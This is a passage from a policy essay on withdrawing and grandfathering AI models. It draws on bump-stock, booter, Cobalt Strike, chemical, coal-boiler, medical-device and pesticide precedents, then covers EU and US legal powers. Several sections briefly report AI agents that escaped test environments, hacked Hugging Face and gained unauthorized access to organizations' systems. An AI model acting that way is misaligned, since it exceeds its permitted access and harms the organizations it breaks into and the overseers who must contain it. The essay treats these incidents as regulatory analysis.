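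Charles Rose, the dean of a law school in Ohio, told The Washington Times that the people who obeyed the rule were probably not the ones anybody had worried about. He may be right, but there are no figures on how the ban affected shootings, and ATF declined to quantify the expected benefits because it lacked data. The agency did estimate that shops would have sold another 62,000 bump stocks a year without the rule. Preventing those sales matters because a future attacker may not own a bump stock yet. Removing a model from the main hosting sites may also stop some people from joining the ten criminals in the invented example, which leaves out this effect by treating them as a fixed group.

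On 14 June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Garland v. Cargill* that ATF had exceeded its authority by banning bump stocks, because a rifle with a bump stock still fires only one shot for each function of the trigger. The gun-control group Everytown estimated that the decision could affect up to 34 states that had no bans of their own. People in those states who had illegally kept their bump stocks now owned them lawfully, while those who had obeyed the ban had lost theirs.

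Someone ordered to delete an AI model could decide to keep a copy until the courts have ruled. A regulator could reduce that incentive by having a trusted archive hold the weights during any appeal. Restoring the model to people who had deleted it would then cost almost nothing, whereas a destroyed bump stock would have to be replaced.

### Criminals who lose a tool

Two campaigns against online crime provide evidence of how criminals respond when they lose a tool, which the bump-stock figures don't show. The first targeted booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks, which knock a site or an internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need little skill.

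In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the largest booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that more than half of the seized sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors than before. Attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40%, and the effect lasted about six weeks at most. Many customers had presumably moved to other booters, so visits to the seized sites would have greatly overstated the operation's success. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attacks, though chats in online forums suggest that the campaign made some users feel less safe and led some operators to quit.

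The other campaign is a closer match for model weights, because it concerned software that criminals could copy. Cobalt Strike is a program that security professionals use to simulate attacks, and criminals use pirated copies to carry out real ones. In 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, which owns the program, to act against the servers behind these attacks. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the number of unauthorized copies in use fell by 80% in two years. Police also flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. By then a newly detected server typically lasted less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

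This is the best precedent for MacCarthy's view that governments can drive a dangerous model underground. It took continual work, whereas the booter seizures came months apart. But the 80% is Fortra's own figure, covers only copies investigators could see, and doesn't show how many criminals switched to other tools. Cobalt Strike is also easier to detect than an AI model on a private machine, because an attacker's server has to communicate with the infected computers.

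### Which AI harms justify a partial withdrawal

The case for ordering a partial withdrawal is clearest when a model gives faulty advice, since most clinics will want to stop using one that gives wrong drug doses. The regulator should still check that clinics don't switch to a derivative with the same fault. The case is weaker when the users most attached to the model are also the most harmed, as may have happened with GPT-4o. But even if 5% of users suffered 40% of the harm and all of them kept the model, a withdrawal that reached everyone else would remove 60% of the harm and still be worthwhile.

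How well a partial withdrawal protects privacy depends on how the breach happens. If a service collects people's data improperly, it collects less with every customer who leaves, so a partial withdrawal works well. It works less well when a model has memorized personal details from its training data and can repeat them. Removing most copies makes accidental disclosure rarer, but a stalker who wants one person's address needs only one copy. A regulator should still order the withdrawal, because it would stop most disclosures to ordinary users, and should also warn the people whose details are in the model.

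Cyberattacks can also be accidental. MacCarthy mentions that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it did not break into other systems. If a model tends to break into systems by accident, its operators are mostly well-meaning companies that would gladly replace it, so a partial withdrawal would prevent most of the intrusions.

Ordering a withdrawal to limit deliberate cyberattacks is worthwhile when the model is clearly better than the alternatives and the authorities are prepared to keep taking down new hosts. The booter seizures suggest that a single round of takedowns would hinder attackers for a few weeks. That may be long enough to patch specific flaws, but the order would also take the model away from law-abiding defenders. Zhang points out that defenders have to guard against every route because an attacker needs only one success. If defenders have no comparable model to switch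 to, the withdrawal could lead to more successful attacks. Regulators could reduce that risk by letting approved security teams keep the model.

A partial withdrawal achieves least against people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues worry about highly motivated malicious actors, who are the least likely to stop and may have other models to choose from. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Zhang reports that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withdrawing any one of the three would have done very little to hinder someone who wanted that help.

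*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because researchers have also removed safeguards from a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own service. This evidence is weaker than the essay suggests, since a host can stop offering fine-tuning or close the account. The essay is more persuasive when it argues that legal liability gives companies a reason to behave responsibly but does nothing about non-commercial misuse.

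Even when the concern is weapons, a withdrawal order makes sense in the first hours after a release if the model is much more capable than any other available model and few people have it. Later, hosting sites and cloud companies should still remove it, because doing so costs them little and may stop a novice. But the government should plan as though capable groups still have the model, and focus on measures that work regardless, such as controlling dangerous materials and preparing treatments.

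### Whether misuse depends on lawful use

A supporter of partial withdrawal could reply that lawful and criminal users are not as separate as the calculation assumes. Lawful users pay for the next version of a model, write the software that runs it, fix bugs and publish compressed copies, and criminals benefit from all of this for free. If the lawful users leave, criminals will have an ageing model that nobody maintains. The table's fourth row would then describe the criminals better than the first row does.

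This is plausible for future versions and for hosted access, which few companies would offer at a low price without lawful customers. It is less convincing for copies that already exist. Criminals using Cobalt Strike often relied on older, pirated versions, which were evidently good enough. Microsoft reports that hackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. The attackers who took over more than 80% of the Irish health service's IT system in 2021 used one of these copies. Cobalt Strike is an imperfect test, though, because the lawful product was still on sale and criminals could steal newer versions.

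Criminals can also do some of the maintenance themselves. Casper and colleagues mention open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Other people can also keep supporting a model after its developer stops, as volunteers did by keeping Stable Diffusion 1.5 available after its official page disappeared.

Researchers could test the reply with the kind of comparison group needed to measure the effect of a takedown. They would track lawful use, the number of new derivatives, whether popular programs still run the model, and how often investigators find that it was used in crimes. If misuse depends on lawful use, misuse should decline some months after lawful users leave, and faster for models that need frequent updates or a commercial host. If it doesn't, misuse should hold steady until a better alternative appears. Models that developers abandon for commercial reasons would be especially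 useful to study, because no police campaign would be reducing misuse at the same time.

The researchers would also have to count crimes committed with any model, or they would mistake criminals' switching to other models for success. Criminals' conversations could help explain the numbers. Vu and colleagues collected more than 34,000 messages from chat channels about booters, and similar messages about a withdrawn model would show whether its users were complaining about broken software or recommending another model.

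## How rules for new products have treated old ones

Legislators who regulate a kind of product often exempt the ones already in use, which is known as grandfathering. The term dates from the Jim Crow era, when American states restricted voting but exempted people whose grandparents had been eligible to vote. Grandfathering AI models would let existing ones stay in use without anyone having to decide that they were safe.

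### The case for exempting old products

The economic argument is that upgrading an old product costs money and may achieve little. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, takes the example of a factory that installed a pollution filter five years ago, before a better one came out. Let H₀ be the harm the factory will do with the old filter, H₁ the harm it would do with the new one, and c the cost of the change. Society is better off leaving the factory alone when

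H₀ − H₁ < c

In an invented example, an old factory does $1 million of harm with its current filter and would do $800,000 with a new one that costs $500,000. Replacing the filter would cost $500,000 and prevent only $200,000 of harm. A new factory would do $5 million of harm with no filter, so installing the same new filter there would prevent $4.2 million. It can therefore be sensible to set a strict rule for new factories and exempt old ones.

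Shavell limits the argument to precautions that last, such as equipment. A factory that inspects its tanks for leaks can inspect them more often at any time, so the argument does not justify exempting it from a stricter inspection rule. Much the same applies to a hosted AI model's filters and monitoring, which its developer can change at any time. The argument is stronger for rules about training data, because an old model might have to be retrained to meet them.

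Lawmakers also exempt existing products for reasons of fairness and politics. Hsu (2006) recounts that when Congress exempted existing plants from new air pollution rules in 1977, supporters argued that owners had invested under the old rules and that a democratic government shouldn't change them partway through. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, adds that owners of existing products can organize, unlike future buyers, who don't yet know who they are. In the 1960s, for example, California's car owners fought off a requirement to retrofit their cars. Established companies may also welcome strict rules for new products because such rules keep out competitors. An exemption may therefore be necessary to pass a law at all. It also saves work for an agency that has too few people to review everything at once.

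The drawback of exempting old products is that it makes them more valuable. If a new machine has to meet an expensive standard and an old one doesn't, owners will keep the old one longer. Stavins shows that where new machines are cleaner anyway, tightening the standard for them can increase total pollution for years. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that fairness does not justify exemptions that lack significant limits.

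### The 62,000 chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is the main American law on industrial chemicals. It gave the EPA a chance to review each new chemical before it went on sale, but let companies keep making some 62,000 existing ones without review. PFAS were among them (Legal Planet, *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*). Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, stress that the exemption never meant the EPA had found these chemicals safe. People took the exemption for approval anyway, and over the following decades manufacturers built complicated supply chains around the chemicals.

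The EPA could still restrict an existing chemical, but it had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. It also had trouble getting the evidence. Before it could require testing, it had to find that existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either might be dangerous or was reaching the environment in large amounts. It issued only 130 testing rules in more than 30 years.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how heavy the burden of proof was. In 1989, after decades of evidence that asbestos caused fatal disease, the agency banned nearly all products containing it. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The law required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with a risk, and the court held that the EPA had not properly considered milder measures than a ban. The court also said the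 agency should have evaluated how toxic the substitutes were. That second demand was reasonable, because companies often replace a banned chemical with a similar one that is also harmful, but together the two demands made a ban extremely hard to defend. The court let the EPA prohibit only uses of asbestos that had already ended. The agency then largely gave up trying to ban existing chemicals, and didn't ban the continuing uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported, until 2024.

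Congress rewrote the law in 2016 to remove the "least burdensome" requirement, let the EPA order tests directly, and make it evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority. By spring 2026, according to Bergeson and Engler, the EPA had finished evaluating 15 chemicals and issued final restrictions on five. All five restrictions were being challenged in court. Bergeson and Engler blame the law's vague wording and each new administration's habit of changing the method. Legal Planet cites an estimate that working through the backlog would take 1,500 years even if the EPA met its deadlines. That overstates the practical problem, since many of the chemicals are little used or probably harmless, but nobody can be sure which ones without data.

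Meanwhile, reviews of new chemicals have slowed down. The EPA used to make more than 700 decisions a year on them, but averaged 185 from 2017 to 2024, partly because companies submitted fewer applications. A review now takes about 500 days on average, although the law allows 180. Bergeson and Engler, whose firm advises chemical companies that want faster approvals, complain that this favours older chemicals over substitutes that may be safer. Still, the incentive they describe is the same one Stavins does. On the other side, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate in August 2026 not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

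### Register or leave the market

The European Union put the burden of proof on companies. Under REACH, its chemicals law of 2006, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, and larger quantities require more data. The principle of "no data, no market" applies to old chemicals as well as new ones. Companies had until 2010 to register the chemicals they sold in the largest quantities and some of the most hazardous ones, until 2013 for a middle group, and until 2018 for the rest.

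Companies gave notice that they might register more than 140,000 substances, and ten years later, by the last deadline, they had registered about 21,500. The difference is a poor measure of how many chemicals REACH drove off the market, because giving notice was free and many companies listed substances just in case. But the staged deadlines did produce files on thousands of old chemicals that American companies never had to justify.

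Many of the registration files are poor. According to Legal Planet, most chemicals on the EU market still lack even basic safety data. The EU chemicals agency has found gaps in most of the files it has checked closely, though it tends to pick ones that look suspicious. Companies could usually keep selling a chemical while the agency pursued the missing data, so the deadlines made them submit files but did not ensure that the files were adequate. The 21,500 registrations are also not comparable with the EPA's 15 evaluations, because a registration is the company's own account of a chemical, while an evaluation is the regulator's judgment.

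REACH places the duty to produce safety evidence on each manufacturer or importer. A similar rule would be useful for old open-weight models, because some of their developers have lost interest or closed. If the duty fell on whoever supplies the model, a cloud company would have to produce the evidence or stop offering the model.

### Coal plants that stayed open

The Clean Air Act's treatment of old coal plants is the best-studied case of grandfathering, and Huber (2011) calls it the most notorious. Burning coal gives off sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. New Source Review, a programme Congress created in 1977, in effect required large new boilers at power plants to have a scrubber, which removes most of the sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. A scrubber for a medium-sized boiler could cost $25 million to $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners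 substantially modified them.

Lawmakers thought a boiler lasted about 30 years, so they expected the problem to end as old boilers were retired. But according to a draft of the main study, *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018.

Exempt boilers may have survived simply because boilers last longer than anyone expected. To test whether the exemption was responsible, the researchers compared them with boilers subject to New Source Review, accounting for differences in age, size, location and type of owner. The rules had applied to boilers of different sizes and uses at different times, which helped separate the effect of the exemption from that of age. The researchers also compiled each state's sulphur rules since 1970, because a boiler exempt from the federal programme might still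 face a strict state limit.

The published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days of continuous operation. If the 60% is relative to boilers without the exemption, the annual chance of retirement fell from 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, half the boilers would be retired after 17 years without the exemption and after 43 years with it.

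Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year and call their estimate conservative. The figure in the 2022 draft was $65 billion for 1998 alone, so the dollar amount is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the study, had already condemned the exemption in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016). The result is not universal, as an older study of printing and paint factories found no significant link between the exemption and the age of the facilities.

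Oren (2016) argues in *Struggling for Context* that Congress did mean to control pollution from old plants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national limits for pollution in the air and told states to make old plants do whatever was needed to meet them, or close. The separate standards for new plants were meant to stop regions with clean air from using lax rules to attract factories, which wasn't a risk with plants already built. In Oren's view, old plants kept polluting partly because the EPA failed to use its powers. The 2022 draft gives Oren some support, since it found that the exemption had less effect in states with their own strict sulphur rules. An exemption from one law seems to do less harm when another law still covers the old product.

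The rule on modifications also caused problems. By the late 1980s some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were so worn out that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000 the company replaced or redesigned parts of their boilers, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit. Owners could protect the exemption by leaving an old plant unimproved. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found that when the EPA began to enforce the rule more strictly, owners of plants at risk of losing the exemption invested less in them, and that the stricter enforcement had no discernible effect on emissions.

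### Medical devices cleared by similarity

American medical device law extends the advantage of old products to new ones that resemble them. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over devices in 1976, it let devices already on sale stay on the market. It also let manufacturers sell a new device, usually without a clinical trial, if they showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the predicate. The new device could then serve as the predicate for another. Most devices that need the FDA's permission now reach the market through this route, called the 510(k) pathway after a section of the law.

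A device can remain a predicate even after a recall. The law rules out as predicates devices that the FDA itself has removed from the market or that a court has found to violate certain requirements, but manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. In 1999, for example, Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, an implant for incontinence. By then the FDA had cleared another company's sling as equivalent to it, and that sling later served as a predicate for others.

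In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined how often this happens. They started with 156 devices that had been cleared by similarity and were recalled between 2017 and 2021 under the most serious class of recall, for faults that could cause grave injury or death. They identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had a predicate that had also had such a recall. Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones. Devices based on a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as devices based on matched predicates without such a recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

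The comparison can't prove that the newer devices inherited the older ones' faults. Some kinds of device are harder to make safely, and matching may not fully correct for that. Some recalls also result from manufacturing or labeling errors that a similar device wouldn't share. But a sixfold difference is large enough that, after a serious recall, the FDA should at least review the devices based on the recalled one.

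The same reasoning applies more strongly to derivatives of a withdrawn AI model, because a fine-tuned model contains most of its parent's weights, while a new device only resembles its predicate. A regulator who withdraws a model should therefore presume that its close derivatives share the fault until someone shows otherwise. Investigators can trace a device's ancestry because every applicant to the FDA has to name a predicate, but people who post AI models online often don't say which model they started from.

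### Pesticides already in the shed

Pesticide law deals with existing stock more directly. When the EPA cancels a pesticide's registration, it can issue an order governing "existing stocks", the product already packaged and released for sale. If the risk isn't serious, the EPA often gives the manufacturer a year to sell its stock and lets farmers use up theirs. That can be safer than having thousands of farmers dispose of half-full containers.

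In February 2024 a federal court in Arizona struck down the registrations of three products containing dicamba, a weedkiller that can drift onto neighbouring fields and damage crops. Farmers had already bought supplies for the coming season. Within days the EPA let them use dicamba that had already left the manufacturer until cut-off dates that summer.

The EPA treated DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions, much more strictly that August. Studies indicated that exposure during pregnancy could disturb the unborn baby's thyroid hormones, which might permanently impair the child's brain development. The EPA immediately suspended every DCPA product, its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. It made no exception for existing stocks, so farmers could not use even the DCPA they had already bought. The manufacturer, AMVAC, soon agreed to give up its registrations,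 and the EPA cancelled them in October. Some farmers may have disobeyed, as some owners of bump stocks did, but they had less reason to because they could buy other weedkillers.

In 2013 the EPA asked AMVAC for data on DCPA, including a thyroid study. It received the study only in 2022, and then acted quickly. American law requires a manufacturer to show that its pesticide is safe, yet DCPA stayed on sale while the EPA waited. Putting the burden of proof on a company achieves little unless the company loses the right to sell its product when it misses a deadline.

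An order to use up existing stocks of a pesticide eventually ends its use, because each application leaves less of it. Running an AI model doesn't use up its weights, so a similar order would let its use continue indefinitely. The nearest equivalent is a fixed period in which customers move to another model.

### Exemptions for old AI models

These laws differ in a few features that largely determine what their exemptions did.

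| Exemption | End date | Who has to supply evidence | Effect of changing the product | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals, 1976 | None | The EPA | A different substance counts as new | The substance, whoever makes it |
| Chemicals under REACH | 2010, 2013 or 2018 | The manufacturer or importer | A different substance has to be registered separately | The substance, for companies that gave notice |
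| Coal boilers, 1977 | None | The EPA, to show that a modification was major | A major modification ends the exemption | Individual boilers |
| Medical devices, 1976 | None | The manufacturer, but mainly of similarity | A significantly changed device needs clearance, usually by similarity again | The device and others like it |
| Pesticide stocks | Often set in the order | The manufacturer, to keep a registration | Newly made product is not covered | Product already packaged |

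For AI, the last column matters most. Nobody could build another exempt boiler after 1977, so the number of exempt boilers could only fall, even if slowly. The exemption for chemicals covered the substance itself, so any company could start making it. A law that exempts "models released before 2027" would work like the chemicals law, because it would cover every future copy. Lawmakers could instead exempt particular installations. A hospital that already used an old model could keep it for a time, while a cloud company that wanted to start offering the same model would have to meet the new rules.

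Such an exemption would also need an end date. *Prospective Grandfathering* (Serkin and Vandenbergh, 2018) draws on town planning, where a city that bans adult bookshops from a neighbourhood can often give an existing shop a fixed period to recover its investment and then close it without compensation, though some courts have rejected this. The paper proposes setting the period before anyone invests. If the government had announced early on that gas-fired power plants would face strict limits in about 30 years, owners could plan for the limits and would have a weak case for compensation later. Similarly, a regulator could announce on the day a model comes out that any exemption will last two years, and a company would then be more cautious about building a ten-year system on it.

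How long an exemption should last depends on how the costs change. Shavell sees little wrong with a permanent exemption for a house that stands too close to the road, because moving it will always be expensive and the harm is slight. He objects to a permanent exemption for power plants, because old equipment costs more to maintain every year while pollution controls improve. AI models are more like the power plants, because replacements improve quickly and people may find new ways to misuse the old model. An exemption that is reasonable at first can therefore soon become unreasonable.

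A rule on modifications is harder to get right. If any change ended the exemption, developers would have a reason not to repair an old model's safeguards, much as power companies put off investment. But if an exempt model could be changed without limit, developers could keep building on it to avoid the rules for new models, as device makers can with an old predicate. A workable rule might let developers fix security holes and strengthen refusals without losing the exemption, but treat a model as new once further training had made it significantly more capable. Shavell would also end an exemption when a modification makes compliance cheap, even if the modification doesn't increase the harm. Under that test, a developer retraining an old model for other reasons would have to bring it up to the current standard.

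No exemption should protect a model that turns out to be seriously dangerous. Building law already limits exemptions for safety reasons. Owners of old houses can usually ignore new rules on distance from the road, but often have to comply with new rules on sewage or safety fencing. The DCPA order shows that a regulator can immediately cancel permission to use existing stock if the law already gives it that power.

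## What AI law lets regulators withdraw, and which models it exempts

EU law gives regulators the power to withdraw AI models, while American officials have had to adapt laws meant for other purposes. But EU law also exempts many AI systems already on the market, some of them indefinitely.

### The Commission's power over models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which suit many different tasks. Its AI Office does most of this work. The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93. According to the Commission's *Article 93* page, it may request that a provider (roughly, the company that puts the model on the market) comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

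*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps. The AI Office first demands documents. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model, with outside experts and access to the source code if necessary. Only then does it request measures such as withdrawal or recall. Article 93 is worded more loosely. A request to reduce a risk has to follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for withdrawal or recall only has to be necessary and appropriate. As written, the article would therefore let the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model, though the provider would surely argue in court that this was disproportionate.

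Before any request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which talks are not enough.

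*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. It can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The Commission adopted this regulation under articles about evaluations and fines, so a provider might argue that it gives the Commission a power the Act doesn't contain.

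Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request can be fined. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, so it depends on the provider preferring compliance to a fine.

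### The first four months

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and has so far used them mainly to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*).

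On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, the requests concerned an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations.

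Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Withdrawal would not remedy an accident during such testing anyway, because the company has not yet supplied the model to anyone.

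By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. Uuk (2026) also reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several nonprofits and researchers wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. There is no public sign that the Commission has requested a withdrawal or recall.

Four months is too short to conclude that it never will. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining powers over them, but issued no fines in the first year. A staff shortage may be a bigger obstacle. Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

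### What a request could require when the weights are public

If the Commission requested the withdrawal of GLM-5.3, Z.ai could stop selling access in the EU and take down its Hugging Face page. If the Commission also requested a recall, Z.ai could publish a warning, write to the companies it knows are running the model, and offer a repaired version. It could also ask Hugging Face to remove other people's copies and derivatives.

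Z.ai could only ask websites that store the file, and companies like Featherless that only run the model, to stop offering it. Article 93 applies to providers, and neither group is the model's provider, so the Commission would need some other law to give them orders. If Z.ai had published the weights under a permissive licence, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, it would also have little legal power over people who already had the file.

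The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, and the definition depends on a measure's aim rather than its result. If the same definition applies to models, a provider whose recall notices were ignored would have a good defence against a fine, because it would have been neither defiant nor negligent. The Commission could then obtain full legal compliance while most copies stayed in use.

The July 2026 amendments hint at how much EU lawmakers expect in such cases. They ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. When people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures. But according to the explanatory text in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these measures need only be reasonable given how the provider distributed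 the system, and the text mentions open-source releases as an example. This is realistic, but it makes the safeguards that a provider builds in before release more important, because the provider has to do less afterwards.

The emergency route would be too slow for a case like WizardLM-2, because the Commission would probably need more than a few hours to establish that a provider had broken the Act.

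### National authorities and AI systems

National regulators can order recalls of AI systems, the products that developers build on models. They will mainly target "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and border control, or in the safety parts of certain products.

Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects a system is dangerous must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then normally have three months to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. Article 82 also lets an authority demand action on a high-risk system that follows the rules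 but is still dangerous.

These authorities have had little occasion to recall a high-risk system, because the main duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They can already act against practices the Act prohibits, but no recall under the Act seems to have become public.

The July amendments gave the AI Office similar powers over certain systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own model. Because OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, the Commission has two ways to act against it. It can request the withdrawal of the model under Article 93, or the AI Office can order OpenAI to withdraw the chatbot. If OpenAI disobeys that order, the penalties can grow by up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it delays. The AI Office has to tell the national authorities before it acts.

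The power over systems is better suited to public weights in one respect, because it lets authorities have website listings removed as a last resort against a serious risk. This power comes from EU product law, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. But a weights file on its own is a model, not a system, so it is doubtful that an authority could use the power to remove copies of GLM-5.3 from a hosting site.

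### What American law can reach

The United States has no general law for recalling AI, but agencies can act when AI is part of a product they already regulate. NHTSA did this with Waymo's cars, and the FDA has comparable powers over medical devices. No agency regulates general-purpose models in this way.

The federal government has tried to fill the gap with voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 set up a framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release (Newsday, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. Such requests can work quickly when a company wants good relations with the government, but they don't work if the company refuses.

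The government issued the export-control order of 12 June after, by its account, Anthropic refused to pause Fable 5. Export law was poorly suited to withdrawing the model because it governs what leaves the country and what foreigners inside the country may receive, so it gave officials no power to cut off American users. It also generally exempts published software and technology. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Export law can therefore stop a company from sending secret weights abroad, but it can do almost nothing about weights that are already public or a model that a Chinese company developed in China.

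For foreign software, the Commerce Department has a more suitable power, which it used in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It banned new sales in the United States from July and updates from the end of September, but let people keep using the copies they had, as South Korea did with DeepSeek's app. The loss of updates still put pressure on users because antivirus software soon becomes useless without them, whereas a language model would keep working as before.

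Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it also undermines safety efforts in other countries. Just Security also finds it hard to see a coherent strategy in the mix of trade restrictions, immigration controls and other powers. Both criticisms seem fair. Companies can't prepare for a withdrawal procedure that doesn't exist, and officials whose only power is drastic will either use it too readily or wait too long.

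### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to destroy AI models they built with improperly obtained data. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is typical. The company had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly telling them. It had 90 days to delete the resulting models and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

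The order probably had little effect on Everalbum. It had already closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its newest face-recognition model, released the previous September, used none of the customers' photos. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, was already bankrupt when the FTC ordered it in 2019 to delete the data and any algorithms based on it.

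The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, went further. Rite Aid agreed to stop using such systems for security for five years, to delete the images and the models developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to delete them too. The duty to tell other companies is the nearest American precedent for getting copies of a model deleted after they have been shared, but it applied to a few business partners whom Rite Aid could name.

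These three orders show that the FTC can have a model destroyed when one company controls it. They are weak evidence that the destruction was complete, since the FTC relied largely on the companies' own statements and little is public about any checks. None of them dealt with weights that anyone could download. The orders also depended on how the companies had obtained or used people's data. The FTC would have no such grounds against a model that helped people make weapons but was trained on lawfully collected data, unless the developer had misled people about the model's safety.

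### Proposals for a power to withdraw models

Both leading American developers have proposed a federal law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published two days before the order against Fable 5, suggests ways for a government agency to block dangerous models. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

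The agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models. In extreme cases it could require the developer to restrict access to models already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to prevent abuse of this power. The agency might have to go to court for every measure, with temporary orders for imminent dangers that would lapse if the court didn't uphold them. It might also need a formal risk assessment or independent evaluation that found a significant danger, rather than acting on its own opinion of the risk. Under that rule, Amazon's report on Fable 5 would not have been enough by itself to justify the June order.

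OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, is weaker on this point. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that a federal centre would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The plan would give a government more information about dangerous models but no power to withdraw them.

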